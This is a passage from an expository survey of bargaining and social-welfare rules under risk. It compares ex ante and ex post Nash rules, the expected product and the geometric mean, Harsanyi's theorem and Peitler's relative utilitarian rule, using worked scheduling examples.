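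A small added risk raises an agent's expected share when u‴/u′ > u″/u, where primes denote derivatives. A risk-averse agent has a negative u″, so the condition holds whenever u‴ is positive, a property economists call prudence. The utility function √w has this property. An agent that receives more hours may still lose overall because it dislikes the risk. For small risks and utilities of the form w^r, it gains overall only if it is the more risk-averse of the two agents.

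Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, tested these predictions on people. In their first experiment, 48 students at Maastricht University bargained in pairs for up to four minutes over a sum averaging €20. One member of each pair would receive a fixed payment and the other would get whatever was left. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The sum was either certain or risky, and the riskiest version was equally likely to be €12 or €28. On average the fixed payment was less than €10, and it fell as the risk grew, as White's theory predicts.

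Two other results went against the theory. First, less risk-averse people gained the most from bearing the risk, whereas the theory predicts that more risk-averse people would. Embrey and colleagues suggest that the partners of these less risk-averse people couldn't see how cautious they were, so paid them what an average person would have needed. Second, the share of pairs that failed to agree rose from 4 per cent when the sum was certain to nearly 20 per cent when it was riskiest, although Nash's rule predicts no disagreement. The risk may have given the two sides different ideas of a fair deal, with one thinking of half the average sum and the other expecting compensation for the risk. The experiment is small, and its participants couldn't make the payment depend on the sum, so it doesn't show how they would have used a full contingent contract.

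### Agents that believe different odds

So far the agents have agreed about how likely each batch is. If they disagree, each computes its expected utility with its own probabilities. The small transfer that gave the earlier condition is now worth p₂(s)εu₂′ to agent 2 and costs agent 1 p₁(s)εu₁′, where p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the probabilities that the two agents give to state s. The probabilities no longer cancel, and the condition becomes

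u₁′(w₁(s)) / u₂′(w₂(s)) = (E₁[u₁] / E₂[u₂]) × (p₂(s) / p₁(s)).

The subscripts on E show whose probabilities each average uses. Each agent gets more in the states it considers relatively likely. If an agent considers a state impossible, it gives up the whole resource in that state.

Suppose agent 1 still assigns each batch a probability of one half, but agent 2 assigns the large batch a probability of three quarters. The ratio p₂/p₁ is 1.5 for the large batch and 0.5 for the small one, so 2√w₂ must be three times as high for the large batch. Agent 2 therefore gets nine times as many hours from the large batch as from the small one. Solving for the amounts shows that it gets 4.53 hours from the small batch and 40.8 from the large one. Agent 2 has given up its insurance to bet on the large batch, and agent 1 has taken the other side of the bet.

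Under its own probabilities, each agent finds this contract at least as good as the insurance contract. Agent 1's expected utility stays at 45.33, and agent 2's rises from 4.76 to 5.32. The table below shows both agents' expected utilities for each contract under each agent's probabilities, with agent 1's first in each pair.

| Chance of the large batch | Agent 2 gets 22.67 hours from either batch | Agent 2 gets 4.53 or 40.8 hours |
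|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (agent 1's view) | 45.33 and 4.76 | 45.33 and 4.26 |
| 3/4 (agent 2's view) | 61.33 and 4.76 | 52.27 and 5.32 |

The two agents approve of the bet only because they disagree about the odds. If agent 1 is right, the bet makes agent 2 worse off and agent 1 no better off. If agent 2 is right, it gains and agent 1 loses, but the bet is still wasteful. By agent 2's odds, the bet gives it an average of 31.7 hours, and a guaranteed 31.7 hours would raise its expected utility to 5.63 and leave agent 1 no worse off. Whatever the true chance of the large batch, unless it is 0 or 1, some contract with a smaller gap between agent 2's two shares would be better for agent 2 and no worse for agent 1.

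Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler argued that a group should defer to a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. On this view, ex ante Pareto is too strong a requirement when beliefs differ, and the agents should keep the insurance contract.

Allowing the bet is defensible when two independent agents risk their own resources, because neither agent's odds are demonstrably wrong and both want the contract given their beliefs. Forbidding it would overrule both. This defence is much weaker for a designer responsible for both agents, who can see that the bet is wasteful without knowing which agent is right.

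Disagreement has larger effects when a single plan covers many events. When the agents' beliefs differ, an efficient plan maximises λ₁E₁[u₁] + λ₂E₂[u₂], so the weight on agent i's utility in state s is λᵢpᵢ(s). Each large batch raises agent 2's weight relative to agent 1's by half, and each small batch halves it. If the agents treat the batches as independent, ten large ones in a row multiply agent 2's relative weight by about 58. AI safety researcher Andrew Critch proved a general result for a machine acting for two parties with different beliefs: any efficient plan must shift weight towards the party that better predicts what the machine observes. Each party can accept such a plan at the outset because it expects to predict better than the other, but the party that turns out to be wrong may end up with almost nothing.

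Agents who all want the same result and disagree only about how to get it cannot profit by betting against each other. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2021) considers experts who share a utility function but have different beliefs about which policy or medical treatment will work. Under Nash's rule, they choose the treatment that is best according to a weighted average of their beliefs, where each expert's weight is inversely proportional to the gain that expert expects from the chosen treatment. More optimistic experts therefore get less weight, so the group tends to be cautious.

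In this setting, a binding contract has an advantage that doesn't depend on the experts having incompatible beliefs. They can agree in advance how their choice will depend on a forthcoming study, or they can wait for the results and then bargain. If they wait, Nash's rule tends to give more weight to sceptics, whose beliefs change more slowly, and the group under-reacts to the evidence. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo show that some advance plan can then leave the group better off in every possible state of the world, so everyone has a reason to prefer it, whatever they believe. They acknowledge that planning for every possible result and refusing to renegotiate is often unrealistic.

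### An uncertain fallback

Agents may also be unsure what will happen if they fail to agree. For example, an agent might not know whether another cluster will have room for its job. If the agents bargain before finding out, Nash's rule uses the expected utility of each agent's fallback as that agent's disagreement utility.

A risky fallback gives risk-averse agents another disadvantage. Lippman and McCardle (2012), in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, prove that when the disagreement payoff is random, an agent's payoff under Nash's rule falls as its own risk aversion rises. In their example, two people are in a lawsuit over an asset worth $1 million. The first can expect $405,000 from a trial, before costs, but is far more risk-averse than the second. If the second person can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, the first will settle for $111,907. If the first person makes the offers, they can get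 $428,955. Nash's rule gives a settlement between these two figures. Preparing for and holding the trial would cost the two sides only $27,200 in total, so most of the difference between the figures comes from the first person's fear of a bad verdict. Risk aversion can instead help an agent when a deal might leave it worse off than no deal, because it may need better terms before it will sign.

Agents that expect to learn more about their fallbacks can settle now or wait. *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) studies how a bargaining rule should handle this choice. One requirement from this work is disagreement point concavity. As *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) explains it, no agent should expect to do better by waiting for the uncertainty to resolve than by applying the rule immediately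 to the expected fallbacks.

Nash's rule can violate this. In the batch example with shared odds, suppose agent 2 is equally likely to find 9 hours elsewhere, with utility 3, or none, so its expected fallback utility is 1.5. If the agents settle now, Nash's rule guarantees agent 2 about 28 hours, with utility 5.29. If they wait until they know agent 2's fallback but still settle before the batch arrives, agent 2 gets either 22.67 or 34.4 hours, and its expected utility is 5.31. Agent 2 therefore prefers to wait, while agent 1 prefers to settle now, because it gets 40.05 by settling and an average of 39.47 by waiting. A contract that guaranteed 28.3 hours to agent 2 now would be better for both than waiting, but Nash's rule doesn't select it.

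A rule that gives both agents equal gains in utility avoids this problem. If each agent can gain g from one fallback and h from another, then each can gain at least the average of g and h from the average of the two fallbacks, because the feasible set is convex. However, the rule requires a common unit for the agents' utilities.

Nash's rule does satisfy a narrower requirement, which Daley and Sadowski (2025) adapt from Peters and van Damme in *Supplement to “Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice”*. Suppose that if the talks fail, the agents have some chance of getting the Nash agreement anyway, and otherwise get their original fallbacks. This improves both fallbacks but leaves the Nash agreement unchanged, because it reduces both agents' remaining gains by the same proportion. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) identifies axioms about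 uncertain fallbacks that the Nash and equal-gains rules both satisfy, and uses further axioms to distinguish the two rules.

All these comparisons assume that agents care about averages. Bossert and Peters also consider pessimistic agents that judge a rule by the smallest gain it might give them. Suppose either agent 1 will have 40 hours available elsewhere or agent 2 will have 9, but nobody knows which. Nash's rule gives gains of 18.67 and 3.06 in the first case and 33.60 and 2.86 in the second, so agent 1 judges it by the first case and agent 2 by the second. Both would accept a trade that changed the gains to 19.30 and 2.95 in the first case and 32.60 and 2.95 in the second, because it would raise each agent's smallest gain. Bossert and Peters prove that an efficient rule leaves no such trades available only if changing the fallbacks, with the feasible set fixed, never raises one agent's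 gain and lowers another's.

Agents can sometimes choose their fallbacks before they bargain. Daley and Sadowski describe two farmers who decide what to plant and then bargain over how to share the harvests. One crop does better in rainy weather and the other in dry weather. The farmers would produce most if each specialised in one crop and they pooled the risk. But a farmer who plants some of both has a safer harvest to fall back on and so gets a larger share. Under a rule that gives both farmers equal gains in utility, they always specialise less than is efficient. They also always specialise too little under Nash's rule, but when they do specialise, they come closer to the efficient level.

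## The expected product: judging each realised outcome

The ex ante Nash rule multiplies the agents' expected utilities. With two agents and disagreement worth zero, the ex post Nash rule instead maximises the expected product of their utilities, E[u₁u₂]. Researchers on learning systems call this kind of objective an expected scalarised return. The rationale is that agents receive the utility of the realised outcome, not an expected utility, so a fair plan should lead to fair outcomes.

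### Why results might matter more than prospects

In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009), the economist Marc Fleurbaey argues in detail for judging results. He starts from a requirement called dominance: if one plan leads to a better result than another whatever happens, it is the better plan. The reason is that you should take the advice of someone who shares your values and already knows what will happen. If one plan has the better result in every case, you know this adviser would recommend it, even if you don't know which case will occur.

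Rules that apply a concern for equality to expected utilities can violate dominance. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help people at high latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being is much worse than without climate change. But if each person's possible gain balances their possible loss, nobody's expected utility falls, and such a rule counts climate change as harmless.

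The ex ante Nash rule also violates dominance in the slot example. When outcomes are known for sure, it ranks the time-share, with a product of 0.09, above giving the slot to either agent, with a product of 0. Yet it ranks a coin toss above the time-share, even though the toss always ends with one agent getting the slot. The ex post Nash rule can't violate dominance this way, because a plan with a higher product in every outcome also has a higher average product.

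One objection is that both agents want the coin toss. Fleurbaey answers this kind of objection by arguing that people may agree on a gamble only because they don't know who will win. He compares a fair coin toss that gives 4 to Ann or Bob and 0 to the other with a plan that gives each of them 2 for certain. Before the toss, both are indifferent. But if they knew how the coin would land, one would prefer the toss and the other the certain 2. We know this even without knowing which of them will lose. Fleurbaey argues that informed preferences should normally take precedence over uninformed ones, so a planner may side with the person who would lose.

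This argument is more persuasive for a scheduler than for agents negotiating on their own behalf. Before the coin lands, the two agents can act only on what they know, and knowing that one of them will regret the toss gives neither a reason to refuse it. But a scheduler responsible for both already knows that its plan will leave one of them with nothing.

### Shared and opposite fates

The two Nash rules differ by exactly one term. Write m₁ and m₂ for the agents' expected utilities. The covariance of their utilities is the average of (u₁ − m₁)(u₂ − m₂). It is positive if the agents tend to do well in the same outcomes, and negative if one tends to do well when the other does badly. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives

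Cov(u₁, u₂) = E[u₁u₂] − m₁m₂ − m₁m₂ + m₁m₂ = E[u₁u₂] − m₁m₂,

and therefore

E[u₁u₂] = E[u₁]E[u₂] + Cov(u₁, u₂).

The first term on the right is the ex ante Nash score. The ex post rule adds a bonus when the agents tend to do well or badly together, and a penalty when one tends to win as the other loses. Suppose a coin toss gives each agent a 50 per cent chance of getting 1 and otherwise gives it 0. If both agents always get the same amount, the expected product is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If one gets 1 whenever the other gets 0, it is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

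Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, uses a similar pair of lotteries to ask how a decision maker should combine other people's utilities. He imposes two conditions. When a gamble affects only one person, the decision maker should rank it as that person would. When two outcomes differ only in the utilities of two people, the decision maker's ranking shouldn't depend on how well everyone else is doing. Under these conditions, the group utility must be either a weighted sum or a multiplicative form. Keeney and Kirkwood (1975), in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions*, also prove that plausible conditions restrict a group's utility to a few forms.

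For two people whom the decision maker treats alike, Kirkwood's result simplifies to

U = p(u₁ + u₂) + (1 − 2p)u₁u₂.

The decision maker sets p by comparing two prospects. In the first, one person certainly gets 1 and the other gets 0. In the second, both get 1 with probability p and both get 0 otherwise. The formula uses the p that makes these prospects equally good to the decision maker. If p is one half, the product term disappears and only the sum matters. If p is smaller, the decision maker wants the two people to share the same fate, and if p is larger, wants their fates to differ.

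The expected product is the extreme case in which p is zero, meaning the decision maker sees no value in one agent getting everything if the other gets nothing. In the slot example, the coin toss scores p and the time-share scores 0.09 + 0.42p, so the time-share scores higher only if p is below about 0.155. A decision maker whose p is above that would toss the coin, even if they care quite a lot about equal results.

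Kirkwood thinks decision makers would often see a difference between shared and opposite fates, but he doesn't claim that one is always better. He suggests that the manager of a shared computer might be indifferent between them. The users work in separate places and are unlikely to compare their service, so the manager won't lose any of them over an imbalance. Under Fleurbaey's argument, though, the losing user would still count, whether or not anyone compared results.

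### When the two rules agree

The covariance is zero when the agents' utilities are independent, so the two rules then give every plan the same score. This explains Igarashi and Oh's Proposition 3.1, mentioned earlier. In their model, agents allocate indivisible items of uncertain value, and each agent's utility for each item is independent of every other utility. The agents fix the allocation before they learn any of these values. No item goes to two agents, so the agents' total utilities are also independent. The expected product therefore equals the product of the expected utilities, for any number of agents.

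The same reasoning works when each item turns out to be worth the same to everyone, as long as the values of different items are independent. In one of Igarashi and Oh's examples, two people divide 100 one-dollar bills and a lottery ticket that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01. Under both rules, giving all the bills to one person and the ticket to the other scores 100 × 100 = 10,000, while splitting the bills equally and giving one person the ticket scores 50 × 150 = 7,500. The rules agree because only one person's utility depends on the ticket.

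A coin toss between allocations breaks this independence, because the same toss determines what both agents get. A common pool also breaks it, because the size of the batch affects both agents' shares. Agents with separate resources may still share a risk. For example, a power cut will stop both agents' processors if they are in the same building.

With three or more agents, the expected product can differ from the product of the expected utilities even when every pair of agents' results is independent. Suppose all three agents get 1 with probability 1/4, and otherwise one agent, chosen uniformly at random, gets 1 and the others get 0. Each agent then has a 1/2 chance of getting 1, and any two agents' results are independent. But the expected product is 1/4, while the product of the expected utilities is 1/8.

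The ex post rule therefore needs more information. Kirkwood notes that if people's utilities are independent, his multiplicative form requires only an estimate of each person's expected utility. If the utilities are dependent, the decision maker also needs the expected value of u₁u₂ and, with more than two people, the expected values of larger products. This usually means estimating the probability of every combination of results, which he calls a formidable task for a large group. A scheduler that uses the expected product must know how likely each job is to fail and how likely jobs are to fail together.

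### The slot and the batch

In the slot example, the ex post Nash rule selects the time-share, because its expected product is 0.09 and the coin's is 0. Mixing the two doesn't help, because if the agents time-share with probability q and otherwise toss the coin, the expected product is 0.09q. The rule would select the time-share even if switching between jobs wasted almost all of the slot's value, since a time-share worth 0.01 to each agent still scores 0.0001. If no time-share is possible, every lottery over the slot scores 0, so the rule doesn't rank a fair coin above giving the slot to agent 1.

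These answers depend heavily on the loser getting exactly zero. Fleurbaey assumes that the utilities cover everything that matters about a result, which could include having had a fair chance. If the loser of a fair toss valued that chance at 0.1, and the winner still had utility 1, the coin toss would score 0.1 and beat the time-share.

The answers also depend on what counts as one outcome. Suppose there are two slots, and each agent's utility is the total it gets from both. If the agents toss a separate coin for each slot, there is a 50 per cent chance that they get one each, with a product of 1, and a 50 per cent chance that one agent gets both, with a product of 0, so the expected product is 0.5. Time-sharing both slots gives each agent 0.6, with a product of 0.36. Giving each agent one slot is best, but if that is impossible, the rule now ranks coin tosses above time-sharing. A designer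 who wants fair results must therefore decide whether to judge each slot separately or all of them together.

The batch example is easier to solve because each part of the contract affects only one outcome. Under the rule, a maximises (36 − a)√a and b maximises (100 − b)√b. Each product is highest when agent 2 gets one third of the batch.

Compared with the earlier insurance contract, taking thirds lowers agent 2's expected utility from 4.76 to 4.62 and leaves agent 1's at 45.33. The ex post rule therefore violates ex ante Pareto. Both agents would even strictly prefer some contracts to taking thirds. For example, guaranteeing agent 2 exactly 22 hours would give agents 1 and 2 expected utilities of 46 and 4.69.

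The rule allows this loss because of the covariance. If agent 2 gets a third of each batch, both agents do well when the batch is large and badly when it is small.

| Agent 2's hours (small batch, large batch) | Product of expected utilities | Covariance | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.67, 22.67 | 215.8 | 0 | 215.8 |
| 12, 33.33 | 209.4 | 24.6 | 234.0 |

A defender of the ex post rule can appeal to dominance again. If the small batch arrives, taking a third gives a product of 83.1, compared with 63.5 under the insurance contract. If the large batch arrives, taking a third gives 384.9, compared with 368.2. The insurance contract is therefore worse in both cases by Nash's standard for dividing a known batch.

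However, this argument for thirds is weaker than the one for the time-share. Whichever contract the agents sign, one of them will wish they had signed the other. If the small batch arrives, agent 1 would rather have agreed on thirds and agent 2 would rather have the insurance, and if the large batch arrives, these preferences are reversed. Fleurbaey would side with whichever agent is worse off, but his argument requires comparing the agents' utilities, and the batch example provides no common unit. The agents also didn't create this risk. Agent 1 can bear it without losing any expected utility, and refusing to let it do so only harms agent 2.

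### Product, geometric mean or logarithm

When outcomes are certain, maximising the product of the utilities, their geometric mean √(u₁u₂) or the logarithm ln(u₁u₂) leads to the same choice, because a larger product also has a larger square root and a larger logarithm. Igarashi and Oh define "Nash social welfare" as the product, whereas *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022) defines it as the geometric mean. When outcomes are uncertain, however, maximising the average product, the average geometric mean or the average logarithm can lead to different choices.

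All three averages give the same answers in the slot and batch examples. They can differ when the agents must accept a worse result in one case to get a better one in another. Suppose each agent gets either a certain utility of 0.5 or a gamble with equal chances of 0.9 and 0.1. Both options have an expected utility of 0.5, so each agent is indifferent between them, and the ex ante Nash rule gives every plan in this table the same score, 0.25.

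| Plan | Expected product | Expected geometric mean | Expected logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 0.5 for certain | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.39 |
| Both get 0.9 or both get 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −2.41 |
| Each gambles independently | 0.25 | 0.40 | −2.41 |
| One gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | −2.41 |
| Agent 1 gambles and agent 2 gets 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −1.90 |

The first two plans treat the agents equally whatever happens, so fairness gives no reason to choose between them. Yet the expected product ranks the shared gamble well above the certain 0.5. When two agents always have the same utility u, their product is u², and squaring gives good outcomes more weight than they have in the agents' own utilities. The expected product would even rank this gamble above a certain 0.6 for each agent, which scores only 0.36, although both agents would prefer the certain 0.6.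 The problem gets worse with more agents, and with ten the rule ranks the gamble above a certain 0.83 each.

The expected logarithm has the opposite fault. It rejects the shared gamble even though neither agent minds it and it creates no inequality. It also rejects any plan with even a tiny chance of leaving an agent with nothing if another plan avoids this, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Since ln(u₁u₂) = ln u₁ + ln u₂, it doesn't depend on whether the agents do well in the same outcomes or in opposite ones. The ex post rule was supposed to capture this difference between results and prospects.

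One could defend the logarithm's caution by arguing that a disaster for everyone at once is especially bad. Fleurbaey suggests that this kind of defence is attractive mainly because a shared disaster might also harm future generations. That reason does not apply if the utilities already include everyone affected.

The expected geometric mean gives the first two plans the same score, which matches the agents' indifference, and it still ranks opposite fates below shared ones. Fleurbaey's main theorem explains why. By dominance, we can replace each outcome with an equally good one that gives every agent the same utility. If Nash's product ranks the outcomes, for example, (0.9, 0.1) is as good as (0.3, 0.3). All the agents then face the same risk, and Fleurbaey requires the group to respect their shared view of it. A plan's score must therefore be the expected value of these equal utilities,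 which for Nash's product is the expected geometric mean. Like the expected product, this score doesn't need a common unit of utility.

Changing from the product to the geometric mean can change the choice even when the agents' utilities are independent. In one allocation in Igarashi and Oh's fishing example, Sam gets only the unexplored ground. In another, each fisher gets a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one. The expected product is higher for the first allocation (100 versus 75), but the expected geometric mean is higher for the second (about 5.7 versus 1). Proposition 3.1 therefore holds for the product but not for the geometric mean.

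The same example shows that the expected product does not guarantee fair results. It selects an allocation that leaves Sam with nothing 99 per cent of the time, because the product is so large in the rare outcome where he finds 1,000 tons. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the problem of where to place a facility. Its ex post objective is to minimise the expected value of the highest cost that any agent bears, which the paper notes is different from requiring fairness in every outcome.

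The geometric mean also has a weakness, shown in the last row of the table. When only agent 1 gambles, the expected geometric mean falls from 0.50 to 0.45, although agent 1 is indifferent to the gamble and agent 2 is unaffected. The expected product stays at 0.25. Fleurbaey regards this dependence on unaffected people as a serious difficulty for the class of rules he favours, which includes the expected geometric mean. He asks why Bob's presence should matter when only Ann takes a risk. The people who face no risk include everyone who has already died, and it would be strange if decisions about the future depended on how well past generations had lived.

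The geometric mean avoids part of this problem. If agent 2's utility is positive and the same in every outcome, its level doesn't affect how the rule ranks agent 1's gambles, though the rule still ranks them more cautiously than agent 1 does. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) shows that rules in Fleurbaey's class can ignore the utilities of the dead only if they are utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of concern for equality, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

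The expected product thus respects an agent's attitude to a risk it faces alone, but not the agents' attitude to a risk they share equally. The geometric mean does the reverse. Fleurbaey proves that a rule can satisfy dominance and respect people's attitudes in both situations only if it ranks plans by a weighted sum of expected utilities.

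## The sum of scaled utilities: the group as an expected-utility maximiser

A group that ranks plans by a weighted sum of expected utilities behaves like a single agent maximising its own expected utility. Some economists think groups should make every joint decision this way. Peitler argues that we expect a rational individual to follow the axioms of expected utility theory, so we should expect the same of a group, or of an arbitrator who decides for it.

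The disputed axiom is independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third prospect at the same probability. If the third prospect comes up, the result is the same whichever option you chose, so your choice should depend only on what happens otherwise.

Nash's rule violates independence in the slot example. An arbitrator with no reason to favour either agent is indifferent between giving the slot to agent 1 and giving it to agent 2. If each option is mixed with a 50 per cent chance of giving the slot to agent 2, the first becomes a fair coin toss and the second is unchanged. By independence, the arbitrator should still be indifferent, but Nash's rule scores the coin toss at 0.25 and giving the slot to agent 2 at 0.

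### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955) gave the best-known argument for the weighted sum in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He proved that if the agents and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group respects ex ante Pareto, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Ex ante Pareto here includes the condition that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every agent is.

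Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics. Write V(x, y) for the group's utility when agent 1 has utility x and agent 2 has utility y, both between 0 and 1, and set V(0, 0) = 0. Compare two lotteries:

- an even chance of (x, y) or (0, 0)
- an even chance of (x, 0) or (0, y).

Agent 1 expects x/2 from either lottery and agent 2 expects y/2, so the group must be indifferent between them. Since the group maximises expected utility, ½V(x, y) = ½V(x, 0) + ½V(0, y), and therefore

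V(x, y) = V(x, 0) + V(0, y).

Now hold agent 2 at 0. Agent 1 is indifferent between a certain x and a lottery that gives it 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. Agent 2 gets 0 either way, so the group is indifferent too, which means V(x, 0) = xV(1, 0). The same reasoning gives V(0, y) = yV(0, 1). Writing λ₁ for V(1, 0) and λ₂ for V(0, 1), we get

V(x, y) = λ₁x + λ₂y.

Anyone who cares whether the agents get good and bad outcomes together will reject the first step, because the agents do well together in one lottery and at each other's expense in the other. In Kirkwood's formula from the previous section, this step requires p to be one half, which removes the product term.

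The proof assumes that every combination of the agents' results is possible, including (x, 0) and (0, y). *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof without this assumption. If the group's utility were not a weighted sum of the agents' utilities plus a constant, moving a little probability between outcomes could change the group's expected utility but no agent's, which would violate ex ante Pareto. Hänni lists an AI agent that acts for several people as a possible application.

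The theorem does not determine the weights, because the agents' units of utility are arbitrary. Harsanyi compared the weights to subjective probabilities. In his analogy, just as a rational person acts as if they assigned a probability to every hypothesis, even with little evidence, a rational group acts as if it could compare its members' utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem neither assumes nor proves that such comparisons are meaningful.

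The scale chosen for each agent's utility can determine who gets the resources. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, imagines a Cookie Monster who gets "a bazillion utility" from each cookie, so that a group maximising the sum spends nearly all its resources on cookies for him. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues that if each agent maximises its own weighted sum of everyone's utilities, all the agents must use the same weights to reach an efficient result. Suppose each of two agents can either keep 2 units of utility or give the other agent 3. If each counts its own utility double, both keep their 2 units, whereas with equal weights both give and each gets 3.

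### Two requirements exclude the third

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, report that many commentators read Harsanyi's theorem as bad news. The theorem implies that a group can do at most two of three things one might want from it: maximise expected utility, respect ex ante Pareto, and care about equality in a way that fixed weights can't express. The table shows which requirement each rule gives up.

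| Rule | Group maximises expected utility | Ex ante Pareto | Concern for equality beyond fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante Nash | no | yes | yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (two agents) | no | yes | yes |
| Ex post Nash | yes | no | yes |
| Expected geometric mean | yes | no | yes |
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | no |

A weighted sum can still favour an equal division of hours. If two agents both have utility √w and share 100 hours, an equal split gives a total utility of 14.1, while giving all the hours to one agent gives 10. Under this rule, a group dislikes inequality in hours as much as its members dislike risk in hours, but has no further dislike of inequality in the utilities themselves.

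Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism, because the utilities in it describe choices between lotteries and may not measure well-being. This matters less to agents that only want to bargain, since they can use the rule without claiming that it maximises anyone's well-being. But it weakens the moral case for the sum. For example, if each extra unit of well-being adds less utility than the last, maximising total utility gives priority to those who are worse off instead of maximising total well-being.

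Fleurbaey and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by letting the value of a result depend on what might have happened instead, so that losing a fair lottery can be better than losing without one. They also don't assume that individuals maximise expected utility. This permits more rules, but much of the conflict returns if we also require that people whom a decision doesn't affect have no influence on it. *Universal social welfare orderings and risk* (2021) finds a similar conflict for policies, such as those on climate change, that affect which people will exist and what they will want.

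### Peitler's axioms

Harsanyi starts from a group that already has preferences over lotteries, whereas Peitler, like Nash, starts from a bargaining rule. Peitler then adds two axioms that an expected-utility maximiser would satisfy. He lets a rule select more than one agreement if it treats them as equally good.

The axiom he calls no benefit of randomisation requires that if the rule selects an agreement when agents cannot use lotteries, it still selects that agreement once they can. An expected-utility maximiser averages over outcomes, so a lottery can be as good as the best available outcome but never better.

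Nash's rule violates this axiom. Suppose each agent can get between 0 and 1, but at least one agent must get no more than 0.5. Without lotteries, Nash's rule selects (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which both have a product of 0.5. With lotteries, it selects only an even chance of these two, which gives each agent 0.75 on average and has a product of 0.5625. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible gain, also violates the axiom, because its choice changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.75) when lotteries are allowed.

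Peitler's convexity axiom applies when the agents can use lotteries. If the rule selects two agreements, it must also select every lottery between them, because a lottery over equally good options is no worse than either option.

He combines these axioms with four others:

- Efficiency and scale invariance are the same as in Nash's theory.
- Weak symmetry requires that if swapping the agents leaves the feasible set unchanged, it must also leave the set of selected agreements unchanged. The rule may therefore select both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not just one of them.
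- Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives allows one to remove unselected agreements without changing the solution, but only if each agent's best feasible utility stays the same.

Only one rule satisfies all six axioms. With disagreement worth zero, it maximises

E[u₁]/m₁ + E[u₂]/m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are the highest expected utilities that agents 1 and 2 could get from any feasible agreement. This is the relative utilitarian rule. Each agent's scaled utility runs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best outcome.

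### The proof for two agents

The proof first rescales the utilities so that each agent's best outcome is worth 1, which scale invariance permits. It then uses a problem with only five feasible utility pairs, for some x between 0 and 1: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1). Efficiency leaves only (1, x) and (x, 1) as candidates, and weak symmetry requires the rule to select both.

If the agents can use lotteries, the rule must still select (1, x) and (x, 1), because there is no benefit of randomisation. By convexity, it must also select every lottery between them. These lotteries form a straight line on which the utilities add up to 1 + x. Every other feasible pair has a smaller sum and is inefficient, so the solution is exactly this line.

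Finally, for any rescaled problem, we choose x so that the largest feasible sum is 1 + x. All the problem's agreements then lie inside the set we have just solved, and at least one lies on the line. Each agent's best outcome is worth 1 in both problems, so we can remove the extra points by weak independence of irrelevant alternatives. The solution points that remain are exactly the agreements with the largest sum.

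Nash's rule satisfies every axiom on Peitler's list except "no benefit of randomisation". A defender of Nash could apply the rule only when lotteries are available, and the axiom would then not count against the rule. But that restriction wouldn't answer the argument from independence at the start of this section, which compares a coin toss with a gift when both are available.

Peitler's result is also limited because it does not give the group a single set of preferences. In each bargaining problem, the group acts like an expected-utility maximiser, but its weights, 1/m₁ and 1/m₂, change from one problem to the next.

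### The slot

In the slot example, each agent's best outcome is already worth 1, so no rescaling is needed. If agent 1 gets the slot with probability p, the score is p + (1 − p) = 1. A fair coin, a biased coin and giving the slot outright to either agent therefore all score 1, while the time-share scores 0.6. If the time-share were worth more than 0.5 to each agent, both the relative utilitarian rule and Nash's rule would choose it over the coin. But if the agents can't use lotteries, Nash's rule selects the time-share, while the relative utilitarian rule gives the slot to one agent and nothing to the other.

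Fleurbaey notes that many analysts consider this indifference to the distribution of utilities a fatal flaw. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing a fair coin for a good is better than simply giving it to one person. Peitler replies that an indifferent group may still toss a coin to break the tie.

To remove tie-breaking as a reason for the toss, Peitler imagines a randomising device that destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives it to either agent with equal probability. If the only alternative is to give the item to one agent outright, Nash's rule uses the device whenever c is below 1, even if it destroys the item 99 per cent of the time. The relative utilitarian rule uses it only if c is zero. This is an uncomfortable result for Nash's rule, although the agent who would otherwise get nothing still has reason to want the device.

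The relative utilitarian rule also has an uncomfortable result when the agents' positions differ slightly. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the output of agent 2's job would be as useful to agent 1 as having the slot. Giving the slot to agent 2 then scores 1.01, compared with 1 for giving it to agent 1, so the rule always gives it to agent 2. Nash's rule gives it to agent 2 with probability 50.5 per cent. Peitler describes a similar case in which an arbitrator can divide a dollar between two risk-neutral agents or invest it in a way that mainly benefits one of them.

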